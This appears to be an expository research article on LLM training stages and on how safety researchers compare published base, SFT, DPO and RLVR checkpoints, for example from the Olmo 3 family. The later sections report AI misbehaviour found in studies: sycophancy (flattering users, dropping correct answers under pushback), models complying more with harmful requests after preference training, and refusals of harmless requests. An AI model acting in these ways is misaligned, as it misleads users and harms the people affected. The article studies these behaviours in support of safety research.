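# Published Base, Fine-Tuned and RLHF Model Variants as Subjects for Safety Research

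## How a language model is trained in stages, and what each stage leaves behind

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build chat assistants from such networks in stages. The first stage, pretraining on a very large body of text, produces the *base model*. Everything after that is *post-training*, in which the developer fine-tunes the base model on example dialogues, then trains it further on preferences or rewards until it behaves as an assistant. Many developers of open models publish the weights from several of these points. Safety researchers compare the published versions to find out where a behaviour comes from, for instance whether a model learned to flatter its users from web text or from the people who rated its answers.

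A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. *Variants* are published checkpoints that share a base model, and a *lineage* is a base model together with the chain of checkpoints trained from it. The *recipe* is the data, objectives and settings used in training. Some parts of a training run are random, such as the order of the data, and a number called the *seed* fixes them. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds end with different weights and may behave differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), a controlled study of one-billion-parameter models, therefore repeated the post-training of its main branches with three seeds and reported the spread.

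A published checkpoint can be an average of several checkpoints rather than a snapshot of a single training run. The Allen Institute for AI releases the Olmo 3 family of models with open weights, data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the team averaged the weights of two runs with different seeds while building its 32-billion-parameter base model, and at the next stage averaged the last three checkpoints of one run.

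### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining data consist mostly of text that people wrote for other people: web pages, scientific papers, program code. The Olmo 3 mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a document, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the model assigns to $x_t$ given those earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually came next.

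The formula does not mark parts of a document as questions or answers, so a base model generally continues text rather than replying to it. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well produce "Lima". It may also produce four options labelled A to D, or a second question about Chile. Quizzes and worksheets contain such lines, so these are equally valid continuations by the only standard used in training.

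To get answers from a base model, researchers write a prompt that makes an answer the most likely continuation. They put a few solved questions before the new one, or begin a transcript in which a helpful expert replies to a member of the public. A transcript with a courteous expert leads to different text than an anonymous forum thread does, so any measurement of a base model's "opinions" or tendency to refuse partly reflects the prompt.

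### Mid-training

Many developers then continue training with the same loss on a smaller, selected mix of data, a stage they call mid-training. Olmo 3's mix contains 100 billion tokens. About a third of it is web pages and PDFs, and most of the rest is code, synthetic mathematics and question-answer pairs. Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics and from 19.8 to 31.9 on code, but only from 64.0 to 67.2 on multiple-choice science questions. A short further stage then trains the model on long documents and produces the published base model.

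The mid-training mix also contains material that looks like post-training data. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues list add up to about 6 billion tokens of instruction data and about 8 billion tokens of "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem before answering. The team included both to prepare the model for later stages. When it left them out of an intermediate version of the mix, the mathematics average was 43.1 instead of 48.7, and every other base-model average was also lower.

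A base model of this kind has therefore already been trained on text in the assistant format. Part of the Olmo 3 base model's instruction data came from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project by the same institute that also used safety prompts. The base model was probably trained on refusals before post-training began. If it declines a harmful request, that is weak evidence that refusing arises from ordinary web text.

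### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. People write the examples, or other models generate them. In its usual form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response with its $|y|$ tokens, $D$ the data set, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. This is the pretraining loss with one change: the sum runs over the tokens of the response only. The model learns to produce what an assistant would write, and the user's words serve as context.

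The amount of SFT data varies enormously. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples, while Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter thinking model was trained on about 2.27 million. About 90,000 of those, or 4%, came from collections of safety prompts. Most of the responses in the Olmo 3 data were generated by other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the team removed examples in which those models named their makers. An SFT checkpoint answers the question, keeps to the assistant's role and adopts the format and tone of its training examples. It can also inherit habits from the models that generated them.

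SFT also usually introduces the *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Zhou and colleagues, for example, added a new token to end each utterance instead of using the existing end-of-text token, which might already have acquired another meaning during pretraining.

Chat templates complicate comparisons between a base model and its assistant. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried including chat-formatted data with special tokens in short mid-training runs. The resulting models kept emitting those tokens, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary words in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The team attributes the collapse mainly to the scoring program being unable to find the answer. They removed the template from the mid-training data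 and left it for SFT. Neither format gives such a base model and its assistant equal conditions, because the template contains tokens the base model has never seen, and plain text departs from the format used to fine-tune the assistant.

### Preference training: RLHF and DPO

SFT shows the model good responses and no bad ones. Preference training uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one; in many later recipes another model does the choosing. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, by minimizing

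$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. In the next step the language model generates its own responses, and training changes its weights to maximize

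$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the checkpoint at which this stage began, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the current model generates. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty, training can push the language model towards odd text that happens to score well.

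Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same kind of goal without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response equals its reference probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

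The reward-model loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, which Lu and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

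with the symbols as before. A worked case makes it concrete. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. At the start the trained model and the reference are identical, both log ratios are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred response has gained 2 nats relative to the reference (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the response is now $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable) and the other response has lost 3 nats, which leaves it with about a twentieth of its former probability. The margin inside the logistic function is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

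The loss would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the other's by 6. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve even as the preferred response becomes less probable.

Training on the contrast between better and worse responses can improve a model even when imitating the better ones makes it worse. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint to imitate responses from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and its benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then used those responses as the preferred ones in DPO pairs, with responses from the far weaker Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones, and the average rose to 72.9. The team conjectures that the strong model's responses were no longer better than what the checkpoint had already learnt to imitate, so it could learn only from their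 contrast with the weaker ones.

A model can learn any trait that separates preferred from rejected responses in the data, including traits that nobody meant to teach. Length is the best-documented case in *Olmo 3*. Model judges tend to favour longer responses, and larger models write longer ones, so a model trained on such pairs becomes wordier. To counter this, the team dropped pairs from the chat data whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Models could learn sycophancy in the same way if raters like being agreed with, which is one reason researchers look for it at this stage. After preference training, assistants typically give fuller and more polished answers than SFT models do.

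### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's responses in place of human judgement. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests. The data contain prompts and a way to check the answers, but no example responses. Olmo 3's thinking models used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat. Chat answers can't be verified this way, so the team had another language model grade them between 0 and 1.

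A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response receives an *advantage*, a number that expresses how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantage and lowers it in the others, and a clipping rule limits the size of each change. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25, and the numerator is 0.75 for the right ones and −0.25 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

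Ettinger and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. When one answer in eight is right, the division raises a correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6; when four are right, it raises it from 0.5 to 1. They also leave out the KL penalty to allow freer updates, and observed no instability as a result. Lu and colleagues keep a penalty towards the SFT model in their GRPO runs. Two checkpoints labelled "RL" may therefore differ in whether the training objective included a term to keep them near their starting point.

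RLVR models are stronger at tasks with checkable answers, and those trained to think first write long reasoning before they answer. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without such reasoning, give an idea of how unevenly the stages act:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
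| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, rated by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the large gain in rated chat quality. RLVR reversed part of that gain but more than doubled the mathematics score. The small changes on IFEval mean little, because repeated evaluations of the same model on it vary by about 0.9 points.

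RLVR can also start directly from the base model. The team published "RL-Zero" models trained this way and found that plain prompts worked far better for them than the templates used with post-trained models, because the base model had seen almost no special formatting.

### One harmful request at three stages

The following is an invented illustration. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's private messages without the partner's knowledge.

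A base model treats the request as the opening of a document. It might continue with another worried sentence from the same person, a forum reply that names a spying app, a reply that calls the idea abusive, or an advertisement. A second sample could be quite different.

An SFT model answers as an assistant. If its training examples included refusals of similar requests, it probably declines in their wording, perhaps with an apology and one sentence of explanation. Otherwise, it may give the steps in a helpful tone.

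The final assistant might decline, mention consent and the law, and offer to help with the distrust behind the question. It might instead comply more readily than the SFT model did, if the preference data favored helpfulness and rarely covered harm.

This last possibility has experimental support. Lu and colleagues included refusal data in SFT and used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of preference pairs, for DPO. In a model whose pretraining had ended on ordinary web text, DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points, averaged over three benchmarks. A sister model whose last 500 million pretraining tokens were text about safety refused no more often than the first model after SFT, but lost only 24.0 points under the same DPO. These models are small and had a short pretraining, and the safety score of Olmo 3.1 Instruct fell by only 3.2 points after DPO. Still,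 models don't necessarily become more cautious with each stage, and the effect of a stage can depend on what came before it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Since at least 2023, researchers have disputed how much post-training adds to a base model. That year, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Pretraining text includes encyclopedias, quarrels, manuals and fiction, and on this view post-training selects one manner of writing from that mix. The hypothesis implies that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

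They tested this with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model given SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference training. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Thirteen of the training examples showed a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail where the intent was implicit. Style strongly affects which response a reader prefers, so the crowd workers' comparison is a lenient test of a claim about capabilities.

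Harder tests have produced evidence against the general claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on increasingly many examples, and found that task performance kept rising with their number, following a power law. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but much of the improvement in score required more. They also found that suitable post-training helps a model use new knowledge, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

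Supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis disagree partly over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no agreed meaning, so the two sides were testing different claims. It restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to reach a given performance. By that measure, pretraining does make strong performance achievable, but achieving all of it from a pretrained checkpoint typically takes a program of megabytes to gigabytes, much more than choosing a format would require.

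A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning does more than increase how often a model gives right answers it could already find, say, once in 32 attempts. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLVR did only this under certain conditions. They report that after their DPO stage, the model also solved a larger share of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts.

The hypothesis has held up better for safety behaviour. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what alignment changed and added only that to the base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

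## Which stages are published, and what a difference between two variants can show

To find out what one training stage did, a researcher needs the checkpoints from before and after it. Few developers publish both for every stage. Many release only the base model and the finished assistant, and some release only the assistant.

| Family | Base model | Checkpoints between base and final model | Final assistant | Training data |
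|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2) | Yes | SFT, DPO | Instruct | Published |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (Ai2) | Yes | SFT and DPO, for both Think and Instruct | Think, Instruct; RL-Zero at 7B | Published |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | Meta's Llama 3.1 base | SFT, DPO | Tülu 3 | Post-training data only |
| Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | Yes, for 1.0 | Intermediate checkpoints, for 1.5 | Yes | Published |
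| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Yes | None | Instruct | Undisclosed |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | Yes | None | Instruct | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Some sizes, but not 32B | None | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | Yes | None | Instruct | Undisclosed |
| DataDecide (Ai2) | 25 data mixes, three seeds each | Pretraining only | None | Published |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Many sizes, extra seeds for the small ones | Pretraining only | None | Published |

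DataDecide and Pythia contain no assistants, but they are included because their developers repeated the same pretraining with different seeds, which almost nobody does with large models. Tülu 3 is useful because it and Meta's own Instruct model are both published models trained from the same Llama 3.1 base, but only Tülu 3 has a documented recipe.

The gap in the Qwen3 row matters because the 32-billion-parameter model is widely used. Without a published base model of that size, a researcher must either compare it with a base model of another size, so that both size and post-training differ, or make no comparison.

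Researchers have to check each 2026 release to see which stages it includes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the Swiss 8B and 70B models, lists weights, intermediate checkpoints, data pipelines and training code among the released material. The finished 8B model came out first, and according to its model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the intermediate checkpoints were due in the following weeks. For the older Apertus 1.0, the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open AI releases are, lists separate 70B base and Instruct models. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights and technical report for Kimi K3. This does not establish that a base model is available, because "weights" in such an announcement can mean the assistant's weights alone.

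Models with close version numbers can also differ greatly in training. Apertus 1.5 continues training from Apertus 1.0 with roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. A difference between the 1.0 and 1.5 assistants may therefore result from this added pretraining.

### The Olmo 3 family tree

Olmo 3 has more branches than any other family in the table. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

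```
Olmo 3 Base
├── Think SFT
│   ├── Think DPO
│   │   └── Think (after RLVR)
│   │       └── Olmo 3.1 Think (32B only; same RLVR run, continued)
│   └── Instruct SFT
│       └── Instruct DPO
│           └── Instruct (after RLVR)
└── RL-Zero (7B only): Math, Code, Instruction following, General, Mix
```

Think and Instruct separate after Think SFT, although their names suggest that they separate at the base model. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint because this raised a development version's benchmark average from 44.5 to 47.8. They report that the resulting model gives short answers with no leftover thinking traces.

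Each line in the tree connects a parent checkpoint to its child, and the difference between the two is the effect of one stage. Instruct SFT is a grandchild of the base model, so the difference between them covers two rounds of SFT, each on more than two million examples. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe rates of 39.0% for the 7B base model, 8.9% for Think SFT and 3.0% for Instruct SFT. A reader who compared only the base model with Instruct SFT would attribute the fall to the Instruct data, although most of it happened during Think SFT.

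Siblings are checkpoints that a developer trained separately from the same parent. The five RL-Zero models are siblings, and they differ mainly in their prompts and in how a program or a judge model scored their answers. Instruct SFT and Think DPO are also siblings, despite their different stage labels.

The final Think and Instruct models are less closely related, because the last checkpoint they share is Think SFT. After it, Think went through two more stages and Instruct through three. The preference sets had 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct. In RLVR, Instruct was trained on easier math and code problems than Think, and at 7B its responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Think. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found higher unsafe rates for Think than for Instruct at each matching stage label, but does not attribute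 this to reasoning alone because the branches' data and objectives differ.

The Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, so it did not come from a single training run. For Instruct, the team ran RLVR from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that did better in informal testing, and chose the final model from the two results. A researcher should confirm which candidate that model came from before treating the published Instruct DPO checkpoint as its parent.

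Olmo 3.1 Think is a later checkpoint of the RLVR run that produced Olmo 3 Think 32B, despite its new version number. The team released the earlier model after 750 steps and the later one after 2,300.

### The gap between two models as a sum of stage differences

Let $m(\theta)$ be any measurement on a checkpoint, such as its unsafe rate. Write $\theta_0$ for the base model and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ for the checkpoints after each stage. Then

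$$m(\theta_K)-m(\theta_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[m(\theta_k)-m(\theta_{k-1})\big]$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any chain and any measurement. It shows how much a two-model comparison can hide, but it doesn't identify causes. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the 32B Think models score 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of RLVR and 69.1 after 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1 Think). The stage differences of +9.5, −4.4 and −5.1 sum to zero, so comparing only the SFT checkpoint with Olmo 3.1 Think would show no change in score.

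The next question is what a single stage difference contains. Stage $k$ turns one checkpoint into the next:

$$\theta_k=T(\theta_{k-1};\,D_k,\,L_k,\,G_k,\,h_k,\,s_k)$$

Here $T$ is the training procedure, $D_k$ the prompts and other data, $L_k$ the objective, $G_k$ the people or models that wrote the example responses, $h_k$ the settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, and $s_k$ the seed. All of these usually change at once between SFT and DPO. If a model complies with more harmful requests after DPO, the cause might be the choice of preference pairs, the DPO loss, or tendencies of the models that wrote the responses in the pairs, and comparing the checkpoints alone cannot show which.

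The formula also contains $\theta_{k-1}$, the checkpoint from which the stage began. The same training can affect different starting weights differently, and the starting checkpoint is often part of the training recipe. In DPO it serves as the reference model, so when Lu and colleagues applied identical preference pairs to several branches, each branch still had its own reference. In RLVR the model learns from its own responses. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues also used the DPO checkpoint to filter the RLVR data. They ran it eight times on each problem and removed the problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

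A hypothetical example illustrates the role of stage order. A base model gives unsafe answers to 40 of 100 harmful requests. Its developer can apply an SFT stage with many refusals in its data and a preference stage that rewards helpfulness.

| Order | Base | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal SFT, then helpfulness training | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Helpfulness training, then refusal SFT | 40 | 60 | 6 |

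Refusal SFT changes the count of unsafe answers by −35 in the upper row and −54 in the lower row, while helpfulness training changes it by +10 and +20. Both rows add up correctly, but they give different estimates of how much refusal SFT reduces unsafe behaviour. This is partly because SFT starts from 40 unsafe answers in the upper row, so it could not remove 54 there. The rest of the difference arises because the later stage partly undoes the effect of the earlier one. The figure of 35 unsafe answers removed therefore applies only to SFT at that point in that sequence of stages.

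Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model, once directly after SFT and once after SFT and DPO. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, RLVR lowered the score from 84.1 to 83.2 in the first case and raised it from 83.7 to 86.8 in the second. Repeated evaluations of one model on this benchmark typically vary by about 0.4 points, so the small loss may be noise, but the gain is too large to be. Each run used problems filtered by its own starting checkpoint, which could also have caused the difference, so the team trained the SFT model on the problems filtered for the DPO model as well. It performed about the same. The starting weights are therefore the more likely explanation, though each condition was run only once.

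### What each design holds fixed

Studies of published variants use five designs. Each row of the table below holds more fixed than the row above it.

| Design | Held fixed | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its assistant | Architecture and pretraining | All of post-training |
| Series of stage checkpoints | Also every stage before the one in question | One whole stage, with its data, objective, response source and settings |
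| Steps within one stage | Also the data set, objective and most settings | Amount of training, and which examples came when |
| Branches retrained from one checkpoint | Starting weights, amount of training, and all of the recipe but one factor | The chosen factor, and chance |
| Repeated runs of one recipe | The whole recipe | Chance |

Comparing a base model with its assistant version can show that post-training as a whole changed a behaviour. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B allow only this comparison without new training, but it can be made across many developers. A series of checkpoints from successive training stages narrows the search to one stage. It can also contradict a popular explanation, for instance when a behaviour attributed to preference training is already present after SFT.

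Checkpoints from within a stage show whether a change came early, late or gradually. The label "after RL" can be arbitrary, because it depends on when the run stopped. In one RLVR run, the safety score of the 32B Think model rose from 68.8 at step 750 to 83.6 at step 2,300, so someone who tested only the earlier release would have reported a different effect of RLVR on safety. The run ended at the later step because the team ran out of computing time, and performance was still improving. Its training set has no safety category, although some of the chat prompts may have been harmful requests.

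Researchers have to train models themselves to learn which part of a training stage is responsible for a difference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety responses. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark when it was trained on responses that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, and with 71% when it was trained on the reasons alone. Because the training settings were the same, researchers can attribute this gap to the form of the responses much more confidently than they could a gap between two published stages. The experiment does not establish whether Meta's own assistant refuses harmless requests for the same reason, because that assistant's training data are undisclosed.

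Researchers can also train different starting checkpoints on the same data. Lu and colleagues compared branches that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, so they could attribute later differences in refusal to that stretch. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) applied one set of safety data to several checkpoints, including the Apertus 8B base model and the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B. The training software changed along with the checkpoint, so a difference in results could come from either.

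Repeated runs show how much two models can differ by chance, which researchers need to know before they can treat a difference found with any other design as real. Repeated runs alone don't identify a cause. The best evidence comes from combining the last two designs by training each branch with several seeds, as Lu and colleagues did for their main comparisons.

### Practical advantages of published variants

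Because variants share an ancestor, researchers can run experiments on their internal workings that are seldom possible with unrelated models. Parent and child have the same architecture, and the child's weights began as the parent's, so a given layer usually does similar work in both. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this similarity to join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another (model stitching), and to copy internal states from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions in the prompt. In two families with a checkpoint for every stage, he traced a change in the models' judgments first to SFT and then to the early layers.

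Such work depends on access to the weights. A researcher with only a commercial interface sees the output text, which the provider may have filtered, and the provider may replace the model at any time. Published weights stay the same, so a second group can run the same test on the same model years later.

Outsiders can also repeat the training of a fully open model family. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2 with a fixed version of Ai2's code. The RLVR stages used the original commands with the same flags, except for such things as file paths and names. Repeating the training requires a detailed recipe. In these runs, for example, a response without the end-of-text token earns a reward of 0 even if its answer is right. An outsider working from a summary of the recipe could easily miss that rule and train a somewhat different model.

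Published variants also have behaviours that nobody planted. Safety researchers often study "model organisms", models deliberately trained to show some fault, which may differ from models that acquired the fault by accident. Ai2 (2026) describes work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on the preference data of Olmo 3. Goodfire found that preference training had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and also more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish nearby. No standard evaluation would have tested for the second change. Ai2 publishes Olmo and has an interest in showing its value, but anyone can check the findings using the published data and checkpoints.

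### Undisclosed data, instruction data in base models, and single runs

The post-training data for open-weight assistants such as Llama 3.1 Instruct are undisclosed, so a researcher can find that post-training changed a behaviour but cannot trace the change to particular examples. Full openness only partly solves this problem. Ai2 publishes every response used to train Olmo 3, but many of them came from models whose own training data are undisclosed.

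A second difficulty is that the base model, the starting point of every comparison, may already have been trained on dialogues or refusals. Kim and Kim sensibly chose base models over instruction-tuned ones to minimize the influence of earlier instruction tuning, but "base" describes only a checkpoint's place in the training sequence.

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Most of the instruction data in its mid-training mix comes from Flan, an older collection of tasks rewritten as instructions, and assistants such as Gemini, QwQ and GPT-4.1 generated the reasoning traces. The later long-context stage reused this mix for about two thirds of its tokens (33 of 50 billion for the 7B model). If the team sampled the mix evenly, that stage added about 2 billion tokens of instruction data and nearly 3 billion of reasoning traces. Some of the web text in the mix comes from a crawl that ran from September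 2024 to June 2025, when chatbot output was already common online.

OLMo 2 is another documented case, since Ettinger and colleagues took their Flan subset unchanged from its mid-training data. Outsiders cannot check this for Llama, Qwen and Mistral base models, whose data is undisclosed, but there are indirect signs of trouble. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies of RLVR on open-weight base models in which meaningless rewards improved benchmark scores as much as correct ones. Mid-training data that contained the benchmark questions would explain this, because RLVR would only need to bring out answers the model had already seen.

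One remedy is to start the comparison earlier. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, before mid-training added instruction data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested such checkpoints with probes that separate true statements from false ones. In the 7B model, the probe's error was 0.151 at the end of the first stage, 0.105 after mid-training and 0.111 in the released base model, roughly a quarter lower than after the first stage. Mid-training also added much other material, so the instruction data may or may not have caused the drop. A researcher who finds a trait in the Olmo 3 base model can still look for it in the earlier checkpoint before attributing it to web text.

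Developers usually choose one checkpoint per stage to publish. The Olmo 3 team tried several learning rates for the SFT and DPO stages, and several amounts of data for DPO. It then selected checkpoints by benchmark scores and by what it calls "vibe tests", informal questions put to the model by hand. A difference between published stages therefore reflects this selection as well as the training recipe. Chance also contributes. Two mid-training runs of the 32B base model with different seeds ended 1.4 points apart on the mathematics average, so a stage difference of similar size, measured on one checkpoint from each stage, could be due to the seed.

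## Comparing base models with their assistants on sycophancy

Comparing a base model with its assistant requires two published checkpoints and no training. Several groups have used this method to study *sycophancy* and reached contradictory conclusions. A sycophantic model tailors its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear, even when this makes the answers worse. It may drop a correct answer because the user objects, adopt a political opinion the user has mentioned, or praise a weak poem because the user wrote it.

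### The dispute over where sycophancy comes from

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave models a short biography in which an invented user stated an opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question. Large pretrained models usually picked the answer that matched the user's opinion, and the rate was similar after various amounts of RLHF. The team called this worrying but perhaps expected, since web text contains many conversations between people who share a view.

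The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 and got a different result. The test covers opinions about research on language processing, and a model unaffected by the user's views would agree with the user about half the time. OpenAI's base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time, and larger base models did not agree more often. Only some later, instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. Adding the closing words of Anthropic's prompt raised davinci's rate only to 56.7%, so those words do not explain the different result.

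Google's PaLM models showed a third pattern. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared them with Flan-PaLM, the same models after SFT on tasks phrased as instructions. On opinion questions, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's view 26.0% more often than its base model. Flan-PaLM had no preference training, so human raters cannot have directly caused this increase. Wei and colleagues suspect the cause is that nothing in the instruction data distinguished a user's opinions from a user's instructions. Sycophancy also grew with model size. It was 19.8% higher in the 62B base model than in the 8B one, and rose by another 10.0% at 540B.

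*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a major source for the view that preference training causes sycophancy. The researchers found sycophancy in five commercial and open assistants, including Claude 1.3, which wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. They also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preference judgements, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. But they tested no base models, and some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too, a qualification that others often omit when citing the paper.

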